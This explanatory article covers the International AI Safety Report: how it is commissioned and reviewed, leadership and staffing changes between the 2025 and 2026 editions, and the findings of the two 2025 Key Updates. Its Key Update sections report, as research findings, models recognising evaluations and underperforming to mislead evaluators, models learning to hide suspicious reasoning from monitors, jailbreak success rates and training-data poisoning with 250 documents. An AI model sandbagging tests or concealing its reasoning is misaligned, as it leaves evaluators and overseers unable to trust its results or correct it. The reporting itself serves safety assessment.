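# The International AI Safety Report after January 2025: its leadership, interim updates and second edition

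## How the Report is commissioned, written and reviewed

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI (AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task) and on techniques for managing those risks. Its writers assess existing research and carry out no new studies for it. Its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's best-known prize) and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI research institute. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by the first full edition, the 2025 Report, on 29 January 2025 and the second, the 2026 Report, on 3 February 2026. Two short Key Updates appeared between the full editions.

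Around thirty governments support the Report, but none controls its text, including the UK government, which commissioned it and supplies much of its staff. Readers need to know how the Report is produced to understand what it means for a country to back it or decline to.

### The mandate from Bletchley Park

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day the UK government issued a statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). It recorded that the countries present had agreed to support an international and independent report on "frontier AI", the summit's term for the most capable general-purpose models. It also announced that the UK, as host, had commissioned Bengio to chair the work and would set up a Secretariat to run the process.

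The statement lists the European Union and 29 countries, including China and the United States. Under its narrow terms, Bengio's team would summarise existing research, point out where more was needed, make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and finish before the next summit. The statement does not specify whether or how the countries would approve the finished text.

In its press release of 1 February 2024, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the UK government named 32 people to an Expert Advisory Panel, one for each of 30 countries plus the EU and the United Nations. (The thirtieth country is New Zealand, which was not on the Bletchley list.) The government also set a two-stage timetable tied to the next two summits, in South Korea and France, and published rules it described as inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN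 body that assesses climate science.

The interim version was ready in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, six months after the commission. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) credited 75 experts and acknowledged that the short time had forced "difficult procedural decisions" and left many issues unaddressed or only briefly covered. The full edition was due in the last quarter of 2024 and came out a month late. The UK's technology secretary sent it to the chair of the House of Commons science committee on the day of publication (Kyle, 2025), less than two weeks before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February. The summit's organisers relegated discussion of it to a back room, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI.

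Because the Report is tied to a diplomatic calendar, it can miss developments shortly before publication, as the 2025 edition did. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model that were much stronger than any the writers had been able to consider. Bengio (2025) therefore added a Chair's note to the opening pages of *International AI Safety Report*, partly in the first person, telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished. The Key Updates later addressed the same problem in a more organised way.

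### From first draft to published text

The February 2024 rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of 33 numbered paragraphs. Formally, they apply only to the interim version and the 2025 Report, and they call for a review before any further edition. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure with the same outline for the second edition, and also gives the order of the steps.

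The Chair, Bengio, first appoints the writers and the Senior Advisers, who are leading researchers serving in their own capacity and not for a government. The Secretariat handles recruitment and may advise on the mix of contributors, but the Chair decides. The rules call for a range of backgrounds and views, and they require every contributor's name to be published. They also call for openness about contributors' interests, which the contributor lists reflect to some extent. For example, the entry for Pascale Fung, a Senior Adviser to the 2025 Report, specifies that Fung contributed before moving to Meta.

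Each writer then drafts text, usually on a subject they know. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton doctoral student who has published on open AI models, led the 2025 Report's section on them (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). The 2026 Report's writing team had more than 30 members under the Chair, the lead writers and the chapter leads. Outside specialists read the early drafts on each subject. The team then combines these into one draft and sends it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers, and a set of companies and civil society organisations.

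The Expert Advisory Panel has the most formal role in this round. Under the UK government's rules, its members should meet at least twice while each edition is being prepared, with Bengio as chair, and comment on drafts. The Secretariat collects their comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

For the interim version, Bengio deliberately took no input from the private sector, to avoid conflicts of interest, and took input from only a few civil society groups. The exclusion was not complete, since Japan's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel was an executive at Sony. But companies do much of the research that the Report has to assess, and in the note explaining the exclusion Bengio invited them to submit evidence for the full edition. Fourteen companies are listed as reviewers of the 2025 Report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, alongside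 19 civil society entries. OpenAI is not on that list, but it is among the reviewers of the 2026 Report.

None of these reviewers can insist on a change. The writers, the lead writers and the Chair consider the feedback and, as Bengio and colleagues write, "incorporate it where appropriate". If they disagree among themselves, the rules give the Chair the final decision on scope, on who writes, and on content down to the wording. This is slightly at odds with the statement in every edition that the writers together had full discretion over the content. The two are consistent if the Chair counts as the head of the writing team, though Bengio, as Chair, could still overrule an individual writer.

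The rules then provide for dissent, in three stages:

1. The Chair and the Secretariat try to bring the members of the Expert Advisory Panel to consensus.
2. If meetings fail to produce one, the Chair decides what the text will be.
3. The members receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

A dissenter can therefore put an objection on record but cannot block or reword anything.

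One member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used this right in the interim version. Seoighe was concerned that the tone was "excessively negative" and might make policymakers think the outlook was bleak whatever they did, which would weaken the document's influence on them. Seoighe also asked that later editions assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. These notes fill a page near the end under the heading "Differing views". The 2025 Report's table of contents has no such heading, but this is only weak evidence of wider agreement, because the rules also allow footnotes and a member with a minor complaint may not think it worth a public note.

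The UK publishes the Report. The 2025 edition is Crown-owned, is numbered in the research series of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and first appeared on the government's website. The page that hosted it, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), now directs readers to the Report's own site, where later editions appear.

### What a country's backing amounts to

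Press material tends to overstate the governments' role. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, which announced the 2025 Report, described it as "mandated by more than 30 countries", which is fair if "mandated" refers to the Bletchley agreement. It also described the Report as bringing together 100 experts nominated by those countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development). That is wrong, because governments and international organisations nominated only the 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel, and Bengio appointed the writers and the Senior Advisers. The release for the second edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), more carefully describes the Report as backed by the Expert Advisory Panel, with its nominees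 from more than 30 countries and organisations.

In practice, a country that backs the Report has supported its production and nominated someone to comment on drafts. Often the nominee is not an official. In the July 2025 membership list on the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report*, Brazil's nominee is a mathematics and computing professor and Mexico's is the managing director of a company, while Switzerland and Türkiye nominated civil servants. Members' other task, according to the same page, is to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

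Governments can back the Report without approving its findings. The 2025 Report states in its disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of any government that supported its development. Nor does it represent the views of the Chair, who is responsible for it, because it is meant to synthesise other people's research. The 2026 Report adds that the Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only" and does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but the Report's rules contain no such step. Backing the Report also does not commit a country to any action, because the Report recommends none.

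Backing still means something, because each nominee could read a nearly finished text and attach a public objection to it. When a country stays on the list without an objection, its nominee has at least let the text pass as a reasonable account of the science. Nominees from China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and the EU all did so in January 2025, which has some value. According to Ali, Kapoor saw the value of the exercise in agreement among people with "wildly different opinions" and in a clear record of where they differ. The United States withheld this limited kind of support when it did not back the 2026 Report.

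Unlike the other backers, the UK chose the Chair and owns the copyright, and most of the Secretariat works inside a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests and studies advanced AI and was named the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The Secretariat coordinates edits after the Expert Advisory Panel has commented, and advises the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. A government that wanted to influence the wording could do so more easily through the Secretariat than through a seat among 33 advisers. However, the UK government states that neither industry nor any government influenced the content, and Bengio wrote in the forewords to both the interim version and the 2025 Report that the UK had agreed to complete independence for the writers. Both are parties to the arrangement, so their assurances are not independent evidence. The stronger protection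 is probably the rule that gives the Chair the final say. The UK government describes this rule as part of a procedure agreed between the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel.

This process depends heavily on one person, Bengio. The checks on him work mostly through disclosure: the contributors' names are public, the rules require the text to present expert disagreement objectively, and any nominee can dissent in print.

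### The leadership in January 2025

Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera ran the writing of the 2025 Report under Bengio. Mindermann, of Mila, was scientific lead and the contact for questions about the content. Privitera, of the KIRA Center, a think tank, was lead writer. Each had held the same role on the interim version. Bengio puts the number of contributing experts at 96, which UK ministers rounded up to 100, and the contributor pages give a breakdown.

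| Role in the 2025 Report | People | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Chair (Yoshua Bengio) | 1 | UK government |
| Scientific lead (Sören Mindermann) | 1 | Chair |
| Lead writer (Daniel Privitera) | 1 | Chair |
| Other writers | 28 | Chair |
| Senior Advisers | 32 | Chair |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 33 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

Governments and international organisations nominated roughly a third of the experts, and none of these nominees helped write the Report.

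The Secretariat had ten named members, in addition to the 96. Eight were at what was then still called the AI Safety Institute, including Lambrini Das, Freya Hempleman and Hannah Merchant, and two, Jonathan Barry and Benjamin Prud'homme, were at Mila.

In a press release on 29 January 2025, the UK government committed to providing the Secretariat until the participating countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home", and it confirmed Bengio as Chair only for 2025.

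## Who stayed and who changed between the two editions

Bengio was still the Chair when the 2026 Report came out, although the UK had confirmed him only for 2025. The team directly under him had largely changed. It had two new lead writers, more than half of the earlier writers had left, and two new layers separated the lead writers from most of the people drafting sections. The Senior Advisers and the Expert Advisory Panel changed much less. The Secretariat kept both hosts but replaced most of its staff at the British one.

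The table compares the contributor lists of the two full editions and the two Key Updates. "Other writers" leaves out Mindermann and Privitera, who stayed on in lesser roles after January 2025.

| | 2025 Report | First Key Update, October 2025 | Second Key Update, November 2025 | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Bengio | Bengio | Bengio |
| Leading the writing | Sören Mindermann, Daniel Privitera | Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl | Clare, Prunkl | Clare, Prunkl |
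| Other writers | 28 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Of these, writers of the 2025 Report | 28 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Senior Advisers | 32 | 23 | 23 | 24 |
| Expert Advisory Panel seats | 33 | 33 | 33 | 32 |

### Writers

Mindermann and Privitera handed over gradually. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues list them as advisers to the Chair for the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and as consultants after that. The First Key Update, which the UK government published in October 2025, lists them at the end of the writing group as "Interim Lead 2026". They probably ran the preparations for the second edition until Clare and Prunkl were in place. The contributor lists include no reason for the change. Privitera stayed at the KIRA Center throughout. Mindermann was still working at Mila under Bengio's supervision in April 2025, according to *Sören Mindermann* (2025), SCAI's biography of him for a Singapore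 conference on AI. By October he was listed as independent.

Neither Clare nor Prunkl had contributed to the 2025 Report. They hold the same title, while Mindermann had been scientific lead and Privitera lead writer. Prunkl works at Inria, the French national research institute for computing. Clare's background is in policy research, whereas Mindermann has a doctorate in machine learning. Clare's staff profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Stephen Clare*, describes earlier work on international cooperation, conflict risks and the geopolitics of AI.

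The second edition added three chapter leads, who do some of the technical supervision. They are Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (a German AI research institute), Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. Andriushchenko oversaw the sections on current and future capabilities, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student, co-wrote one of those sections, "Current Capabilities", according to the University of Cambridge's *MMLL PhD student contributes to International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hu's drafting was therefore supervised by a chapter lead, two lead writers and the Chair.

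The other new layer is four core writers: Philip Fox, Nestor Maslej, Conor McGlynn and Shalaleh Rismani. They and the chapter leads wrote for both Key Updates and the 2026 Report, while each of the other 24 writers worked on one Key Update at most. The new structure gave the Report a small standing team for the first time, which it needed to publish three documents in five months.

Of the 28 writers of the 2025 Report, 13 came back:

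- Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper, Philip Fox, Anson Ho and Sayash Kapoor
- Sam Manning, Vasilios Mavroudis, Jessica Newman and Kwan Yee Ng
- Girish Sastry, Elizabeth Seger, Lucia Velasco and Nicole Wheeler

The 15 who did not return include Yejin Choi, Deborah Raji, Chinasa Okolo and Florian Tramèr. Another of the 15, Tobin South, still sent comments on the Second Key Update and is named in its acknowledgements. Eighteen people were new.

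Nearly half the writers carried over, but most of them were in the wider group. Among the nine lead writers, chapter leads and core writers, who made up the top three layers, only Fox had written for the 2025 Report. The second edition therefore relied heavily on Fox, Bengio, and the consultants Mindermann and Privitera for knowledge of how the first was made.

### Senior Advisers

Nine of the 32 Senior Advisers had left by October 2025, and nobody had replaced them: Olubayo Adekanmbi, David Dalrymple, Edward Felten, Pascale Fung, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, Andreas Krause, Percy Liang, Alice Oh and Dawn Song. Bengio noted in the 2025 Report that Adekanmbi and Fung had already moved to companies, Adekanmbi to EqualyzAI. The moves may explain why the two did not continue, though he did not say so. No reason has been published for the other seven departures.

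The remaining 23 served on both Key Updates and the 2026 Report. The only newcomer was the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who served on the 2026 Report alone.

Felten's status in the 2026 Report is unclear. The contributor page lists 24 Senior Advisers without Felten, but the recommended citation at the back includes Felten, making 25. Felten may have returned late, or the name may be left over from an older list. The table above uses the contributor page.

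### The Expert Advisory Panel

Governments and international organisations choose these members, so Bengio does not control the turnover. Twenty-five of the 33 members from January 2025 were still members for the 2026 Report. The UK government's list of the people advising Bengio on 4 July 2025, roughly midway between the two editions, shows that the changes came in two waves.

| Seat | January 2025 | 4 July 2025 | 2026 Report |
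|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Vacant | Liming Zhu |
| Philippines | Dominic Vincent Ligot | Vacant | New member |
| Kenya | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Kerema |
| OECD | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Plonk |
| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | AlMalek |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Avrin | New member |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Seoighe | New member |

The United States also changed its nominee before July, and then had nobody on the final list.

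Australia's seat is the best documented. Fox, of the University of New South Wales, held it for the 2025 Report. In July, the UK government was still "awaiting nomination" of a successor. The Australian industry department names Zhu as the country's adviser to Bengio and colleagues for the second edition. Zhu is research director at Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO.

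The three new members in the table's last column are Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght. The recommended citation of the 2026 Report lists them without countries, but France, Ireland and the Philippines are the only seats left once everyone else is matched with a country.

The UK government gave no reasons for the changes up to July. Two of them look like ordinary staff turnover. Kenya's new member works in the same ministry as the old one, and the OECD replaced the head of its science and technology directorate with the deputy. (The July list should be read with a little care, since it gives South Korea's member, a professor at Seoul National University, the job title of Nigeria's.)

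Ireland's change is the one most likely to raise questions, because the Expert Advisory Panel lost its only member with a record of disagreeing in print. Seoighe wrote the objections printed in the interim version, but stayed for the whole of the 2025 Report and was still a member more than a year after objecting. That timing makes it unlikely that Seoighe was replaced because of the dissent, and the Irish government, not the Chair, chose the nominee.

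### The Secretariat

A month after the 2025 Report came out, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Secretariat stayed at the institute, and the Report kept "Safety" in its title.

The staff grew and the balance between the two hosts shifted.

| Named Secretariat staff | UK institute | Mila | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Report | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| First Key Update | 9 | 5 | 14 |
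| Second Key Update | 8 | 5 | 13 |

Of the eight people at the British institute in January, only Freya Hempleman and Hannah Merchant were still on the list in November. The original two at Mila, Jonathan Barry and Benjamin Prud'homme, remained, and Marc-Antoine Guérard, Claire Latendresse and Cassidy MacNeil had joined them.

Mila's role goes beyond hosting a second office for the same civil-service work. Mila's *Cassidy MacNeil* lists MacNeil as senior assistant and operations lead of Bengio's own office. The "Office of the Chair" issued the press releases of November 2025 and February 2026, and one of them, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, directs journalists to the press teams of both Mila and the British department. However, the February release, carried by PR Newswire, names only the UK AI Security Institute as the Secretariat's home.

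Mila's share of the staff rose from a fifth to more than a third. This makes the Report depend slightly less on the UK government, whose staff coordinate the edits, and slightly more on the Chair.

### Bengio's other posts

Bengio was Mila's founder and scientific director when the 2025 Report launched, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). He has since moved to the lighter role of scientific adviser there and taken on two larger posts elsewhere.

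In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit AI safety laboratory in Montréal with about 30 staff, and became its co-president and scientific director. LawZero is trying to build what it calls "Scientist AI", a system that would make predictions about the world without having goals or acting on its own. Its funders include the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Founders Pledge, according to a World Economic Forum biography of him.

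The second post is at the UN Panel, a body of 40 experts that also assesses the science of AI. Its members began three-year terms on 12 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. Mila reports that they released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

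An obvious worry is that Yoshua Bengio, a scientist with strong public views, now has a great deal of influence over what governments are told about the evidence. According to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, he resolved in 2023 to spend the rest of his career reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe and making AI benefit everyone. Fortune (2026) called him one of the AI industry's "most alarmed voices" of recent years. In his interview with the magazine, published less than three weeks before the 2026 Report, he said that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest safety risks, and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin".

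A Chair with these commitments could overstate the dangers. The Report also assesses technical safeguards, and he could be too generous to the kind that his own laboratory, LawZero, is developing. LawZero has no shareholders, but it has donors to persuade and a research programme to defend.

The UN post began nine days after the 2026 Report came out, so it cannot have affected that text much, if at all. It could cause a different problem later, if governments treat agreement between the Report and the UN Panel as two independent confirmations. Besides Bengio, the Senior Adviser Teresa Ludermir belongs to both, as the United Nations' *Panel Members* shows.

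The overlap extends to *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a document linked to an international exchange on AI safety in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann were lead writers, and Bengio was on the 14-member steering committee, along with four people who had been Senior Advisers to at least one edition of the Report (Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang). Some of this overlap is unavoidable in a small field, but these documents are less independent of one another than their different sponsors suggest.

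The Report discloses Bengio's connection to LawZero fairly well, since both Key Updates print LawZero beside his name. The 2026 Report also puts an asterisk on references that come from a for-profit AI company or have a majority of authors affiliated with one. This partly meets the demand in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the UN Panel's independence should cover whose evidence it admits and how it weighs the origin of that evidence. But the asterisk does not cover non-profit laboratories, so a paper from LawZero would not carry one.

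The mix of people is probably the better protection. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share much of Bengio's alarm, stayed as Senior Advisers, as did Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of predictions of AI catastrophe. Kapoor, who has often written with Narayanan, stayed as a writer. Nothing in the turnover suggests that Bengio removed people who disagree with him. Still, he appointed all of them, and the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members he does not choose, can only object in print.

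At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides the procedures, including those on conflicts of interest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, the Report's Chair helped agree its rules, and he has the final say even on subjects LawZero works on. The safeguards are therefore better at exposing bias afterwards than at preventing it.

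Bengio tries to keep his own opinions apart from the Report. In *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview for the launch of the 2026 Report, he said he was giving two of his answers as a researcher and not as Chair. One was that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest. The other was that he did not know whether anyone would solve alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) before AI becomes transformative. Both answers go beyond a review of evidence, so he was right to separate them from his role as Chair.

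Elsewhere in the same interview, the line between assessing evidence and calling for action is less clear. Bengio said that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". The first statement is the kind of judgement about evidence that the Report exists to make. The second is closer to a call for action, which the Report avoids. Transformer did not point out the difference, and used a version of the second statement as its headline.

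## The two Key Updates of 2025

The new writing team's first publications were two Key Updates. The First Key Update, published on 15 October 2025, covered AI capabilities and the risks that follow from them. The Second Key Update, published on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management. The team added them because AI was changing too fast for yearly publication, a problem already clear in January from OpenAI's o3 results.

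### Why the team added interim reports

In the foreword to the First Key Update, Bengio wrote that significant changes in AI can occur "on a timescale of months, sometimes weeks". *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives as its main example reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In January 2025 these models were new and their implications were uncertain, but by October millions of people used them every day. The article adds that people get used to new abilities so quickly that they struggle to judge how fast AI is improving. If so, regular comparisons with an earlier date are useful even to readers who follow the news.

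A Key Update has around 20 pages of main text, compared with more than 200 in the 2025 Report, and covers fewer topics. The First Key Update covers capabilities and five areas of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions (chatbots designed for ongoing personal relationships), jobs, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It has no sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental effects or market concentration, each of which had its own section in the 2025 Report. The Second Key Update covers only risk management and leaves society's resilience to AI harms for the 2026 Report.

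The Key Updates were probably also reviewed less extensively than the full editions. Neither lists any company or civil society organisation as a reviewer, while each full edition lists more than 30. The First Key Update thanks five individuals for comments and support, and the Second thanks three. Bengio and colleagues wrote in their article, however, that the format kept the Report's standards, expert input and international backing.

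One piece of evidence against this is *Second key update* (2025), in which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources names four Australian organisations as contributors. But all four are among the reviewers of the 2026 Report, and the department revised its page in June 2026, so it may have taken the names from that Report.

### The First Key Update: capabilities

According to the First Key Update, many of the biggest gains of the past year came from two techniques that do not require a larger model. One is a newer use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems correctly. The other is giving a model more computing power when it answers, so that it can write longer chains of reasoning and compare several solutions. Size still mattered somewhat, since the four largest training runs to date all produced models published in 2025.

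In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The table gives other results. The FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond figures are from the article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, and the rest are from the First Key Update.

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in over 100 fields) | Under 5%, models from early 2024 | About 26% |
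| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | About 40%, late 2024 | Over 60% |
| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | About 10%, start of 2025 | About 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | About 75%, December 2024 | 85% |
| Length of software task completed with 50% reliability | 18 minutes, a year earlier | Over 2 hours |

The last row measures tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. A model with a score of two hours fails about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. In their article, Bengio and colleagues describe a rise from about 40 minutes in January 2025, which is probably the same trend with a later starting point. The 2026 Report gives a figure lower than two hours, half an hour, for tasks that AI agents can complete "reliably", almost certainly because it applies a stricter success rate.

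These figures all describe 2025. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

The First Key Update questioned whether test scores carried over fully to real work. Some models had apparently memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, since their output matched its problems word for word by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tests. Scores on some reasoning tests fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. In a simulated customer service job, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks, and in a simulated software firm they completed 30%.

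Evidence from real programmers was mixed. In large experiments at several companies, programmers with AI help completed 26% more tasks. But in another study, AI tools made 16 experienced developers 19% slower on code they knew well. The update also reported little change in overall employment or wages, although some studies pointed to fewer jobs for young workers in occupations that use AI heavily.

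The Key Updates' caution about real work has held up better than the scores they cited. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### The First Key Update: cyber risks and models that recognise tests

On cyberattacks, the first Key Update relied partly on a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which judged with 95–100% confidence that AI would make attacks more effective by 2027. AI companies had also reported that criminal and state-linked groups were using their models.

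In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the software flaws and repaired 61%, across 54 million lines of code. The flaws were synthetic, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that nobody knows about. The executive summary of the 2026 Report doesn't mention that the flaws were synthetic and describes them as vulnerabilities "present in real software".

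The First Key Update does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. But most attacks take several steps, and defenders can detect an attack at any of them. AI systems were still poor at carrying out a whole attack without human guidance, so the update considers people working with AI to be the main near-term threat.

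In a small number of studies, models identified that they were being evaluated and produced output that misled the evaluators, for example by performing worse than they could. This is awkward for the Report because much of its information for governments about dangerous capabilities comes from such evaluations. If models behave differently when tested, developers could release a dangerous model without knowing it.

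The Key Update stressed that this evidence came mainly from laboratories. It described reading a model's intermediate reasoning as a possible remedy, but noted that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Less than four months later, the 2026 Report used stronger language, stating that models now "regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests".

### Biological risk from one edition to the next

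All three documents cover biological risk, so it is a good case for seeing what the interim step added. The 2025 Report recorded that OpenAI had raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium" because of its o1 model. Evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological weapons above those of experts with PhDs 72% of the time. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts with planning, but it had not tested whether the model would help novices, which the Report identified as a gap.

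By the time of the First Key Update, three companies had responded to the concern that their models could give novices dangerous help. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, as did OpenAI with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Both companies lacked definitive evidence that their models crossed the relevant danger threshold but could not rule it out. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after judging that the model's technical knowledge was an early warning sign.

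The Key Update also cited a study in which a model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. It warned that many studies in this area lacked peer review or independent replication, and that experts still disagreed about whether AI would help realistic attackers much.

The 2026 Report covers the same three companies in a box and repeats the virology result. It mainly adds evidence from trials that compare people who have AI help with people who have only the internet. One recent trial, on harmless stand-in tasks, found that models without safeguards gave substantial assistance. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models. The report also explains that such trials are rare because researchers risk breaking national security laws or weapons treaties, and because much of the relevant data is classified.

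The First Key Update therefore informed governments almost 16 weeks before the full edition that companies had moved from rating this risk to acting on it. The full edition gave governments more evidence for judging whether the companies were right. The extra time does not fully explain this difference. The positive trial appears to come from the same Anthropic document that the First Key Update cites for the company's safeguards, so the update could have included it in October.

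### The Second Key Update: safeguards and how they fail

The Second Key Update starts from the premise that every current safeguard has weaknesses. Developers therefore use several in sequence, during training, in the finished product and after release, so that one can catch what another misses. The update calls this "defence-in-depth".

The most common form of safety training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. Raters can be inconsistent or wrong, and in 2025 researchers worked on ways to detect misleading patterns in the feedback and on tools to help raters spot errors. Developers also attack their own models and train them to resist such attacks. Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This seemed to work better against complex abilities,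 such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text.

According to developers' own figures, prompt injection (input designed to get around a model's safeguards) gradually became less successful across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. In one study, members of the public produced more than 60,000 successful attacks. Another study found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model of any size misbehave in response to particular prompts.

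The figure of one half applies to skilled people trying to break a model, not to ordinary use. Still, developers cannot count on training alone to stop a determined attacker. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because a small amount of further training can undo their protections. The update says these models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

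Monitoring is meant to catch some of the problems that training misses. Developers can check the hardware a model runs on, users' requests, the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and its output. Written reasoning is useful but fragile evidence. If developers use what they find in it to train the model, the model may learn to hide suspicious steps while still producing the unwanted result. AI agents are harder to monitor because they act quickly and in complicated settings, so some developers now require users to approve an agent's plan before the agent acts.

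Techniques for marking AI-made content also improved. A watermark is a subtle pattern in a text's wording, an image's pixels or a recording's sound waves. In one study, researchers combined several methods so that people could still verify an image's origin after compression and some kinds of editing. But fairly simple processing can remove or forge many watermarks, so a missing one is poor evidence that a person made something. The update judged that defences lagged behind attacks.

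The most widely spread finding was that at least 12 companies had published or announced a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document describing how they will test and control their most capable models. The number had more than doubled in 2025. The 12 are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Most of the frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI, and they typically set capability thresholds that trigger stronger protections.

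The count alone is weak evidence of safety, because many of the measures are voluntary and the frameworks often fail to define how much risk is acceptable. One cited study found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-made content and worst on protecting their models from theft. Governments had also begun to set expectations, including through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a new version of China's safety framework, but most of these efforts were too recent to assess.

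### What the format gained

The Key Updates brought evidence to policymakers sooner, but by less than their rationale suggests. Bengio argued that important changes can happen within weeks, yet the First Key Update came eight and a half months after the 2025 Report. The Second came only ten weeks before the 2026 Report, and the two draw on nearly the same period of research, since the 2026 Report covers evidence published before December 2025.

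The First Key Update was produced quickly but still had to wait for other people's studies, and its newest figures for Humanity's Last Exam and task length dated from August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest task length had risen from just over two hours to about five by mid-January 2026. The update's explanations of why capabilities were improving and what the tests failed to measure can stay useful for longer than its figures.

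Because the Key Updates cover only selected subjects, a reader of both would not learn whether the evidence on privacy or bias had changed since January 2025, and might wrongly assume that it had not. The newest evidence also tends to come from AI companies, which made the three decisions on biological safeguards and supplied the success rates for attacks and many of the reports of criminal use. Faster publication leaves less time for others to check the companies' claims.

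The documented example of governments using the Key Updates is publicity. The Australian industry department posted a page for each update, *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update*, dated the day of release. These pages do not show that officials relied on the findings in a decision. The department also misreported the best-known finding, writing that 12 companies had published frameworks in 2025, when 12 was the running total and only somewhat more than half were new that year.

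## The second edition and the Report's future

The 2026 Report came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Planning had begun a year earlier, within weeks of the first edition. The plan was public by November 2025, since the contributor page Bengio published with the Second Key Update pointed readers to the Expert Advisory Panel for the 2026 edition.

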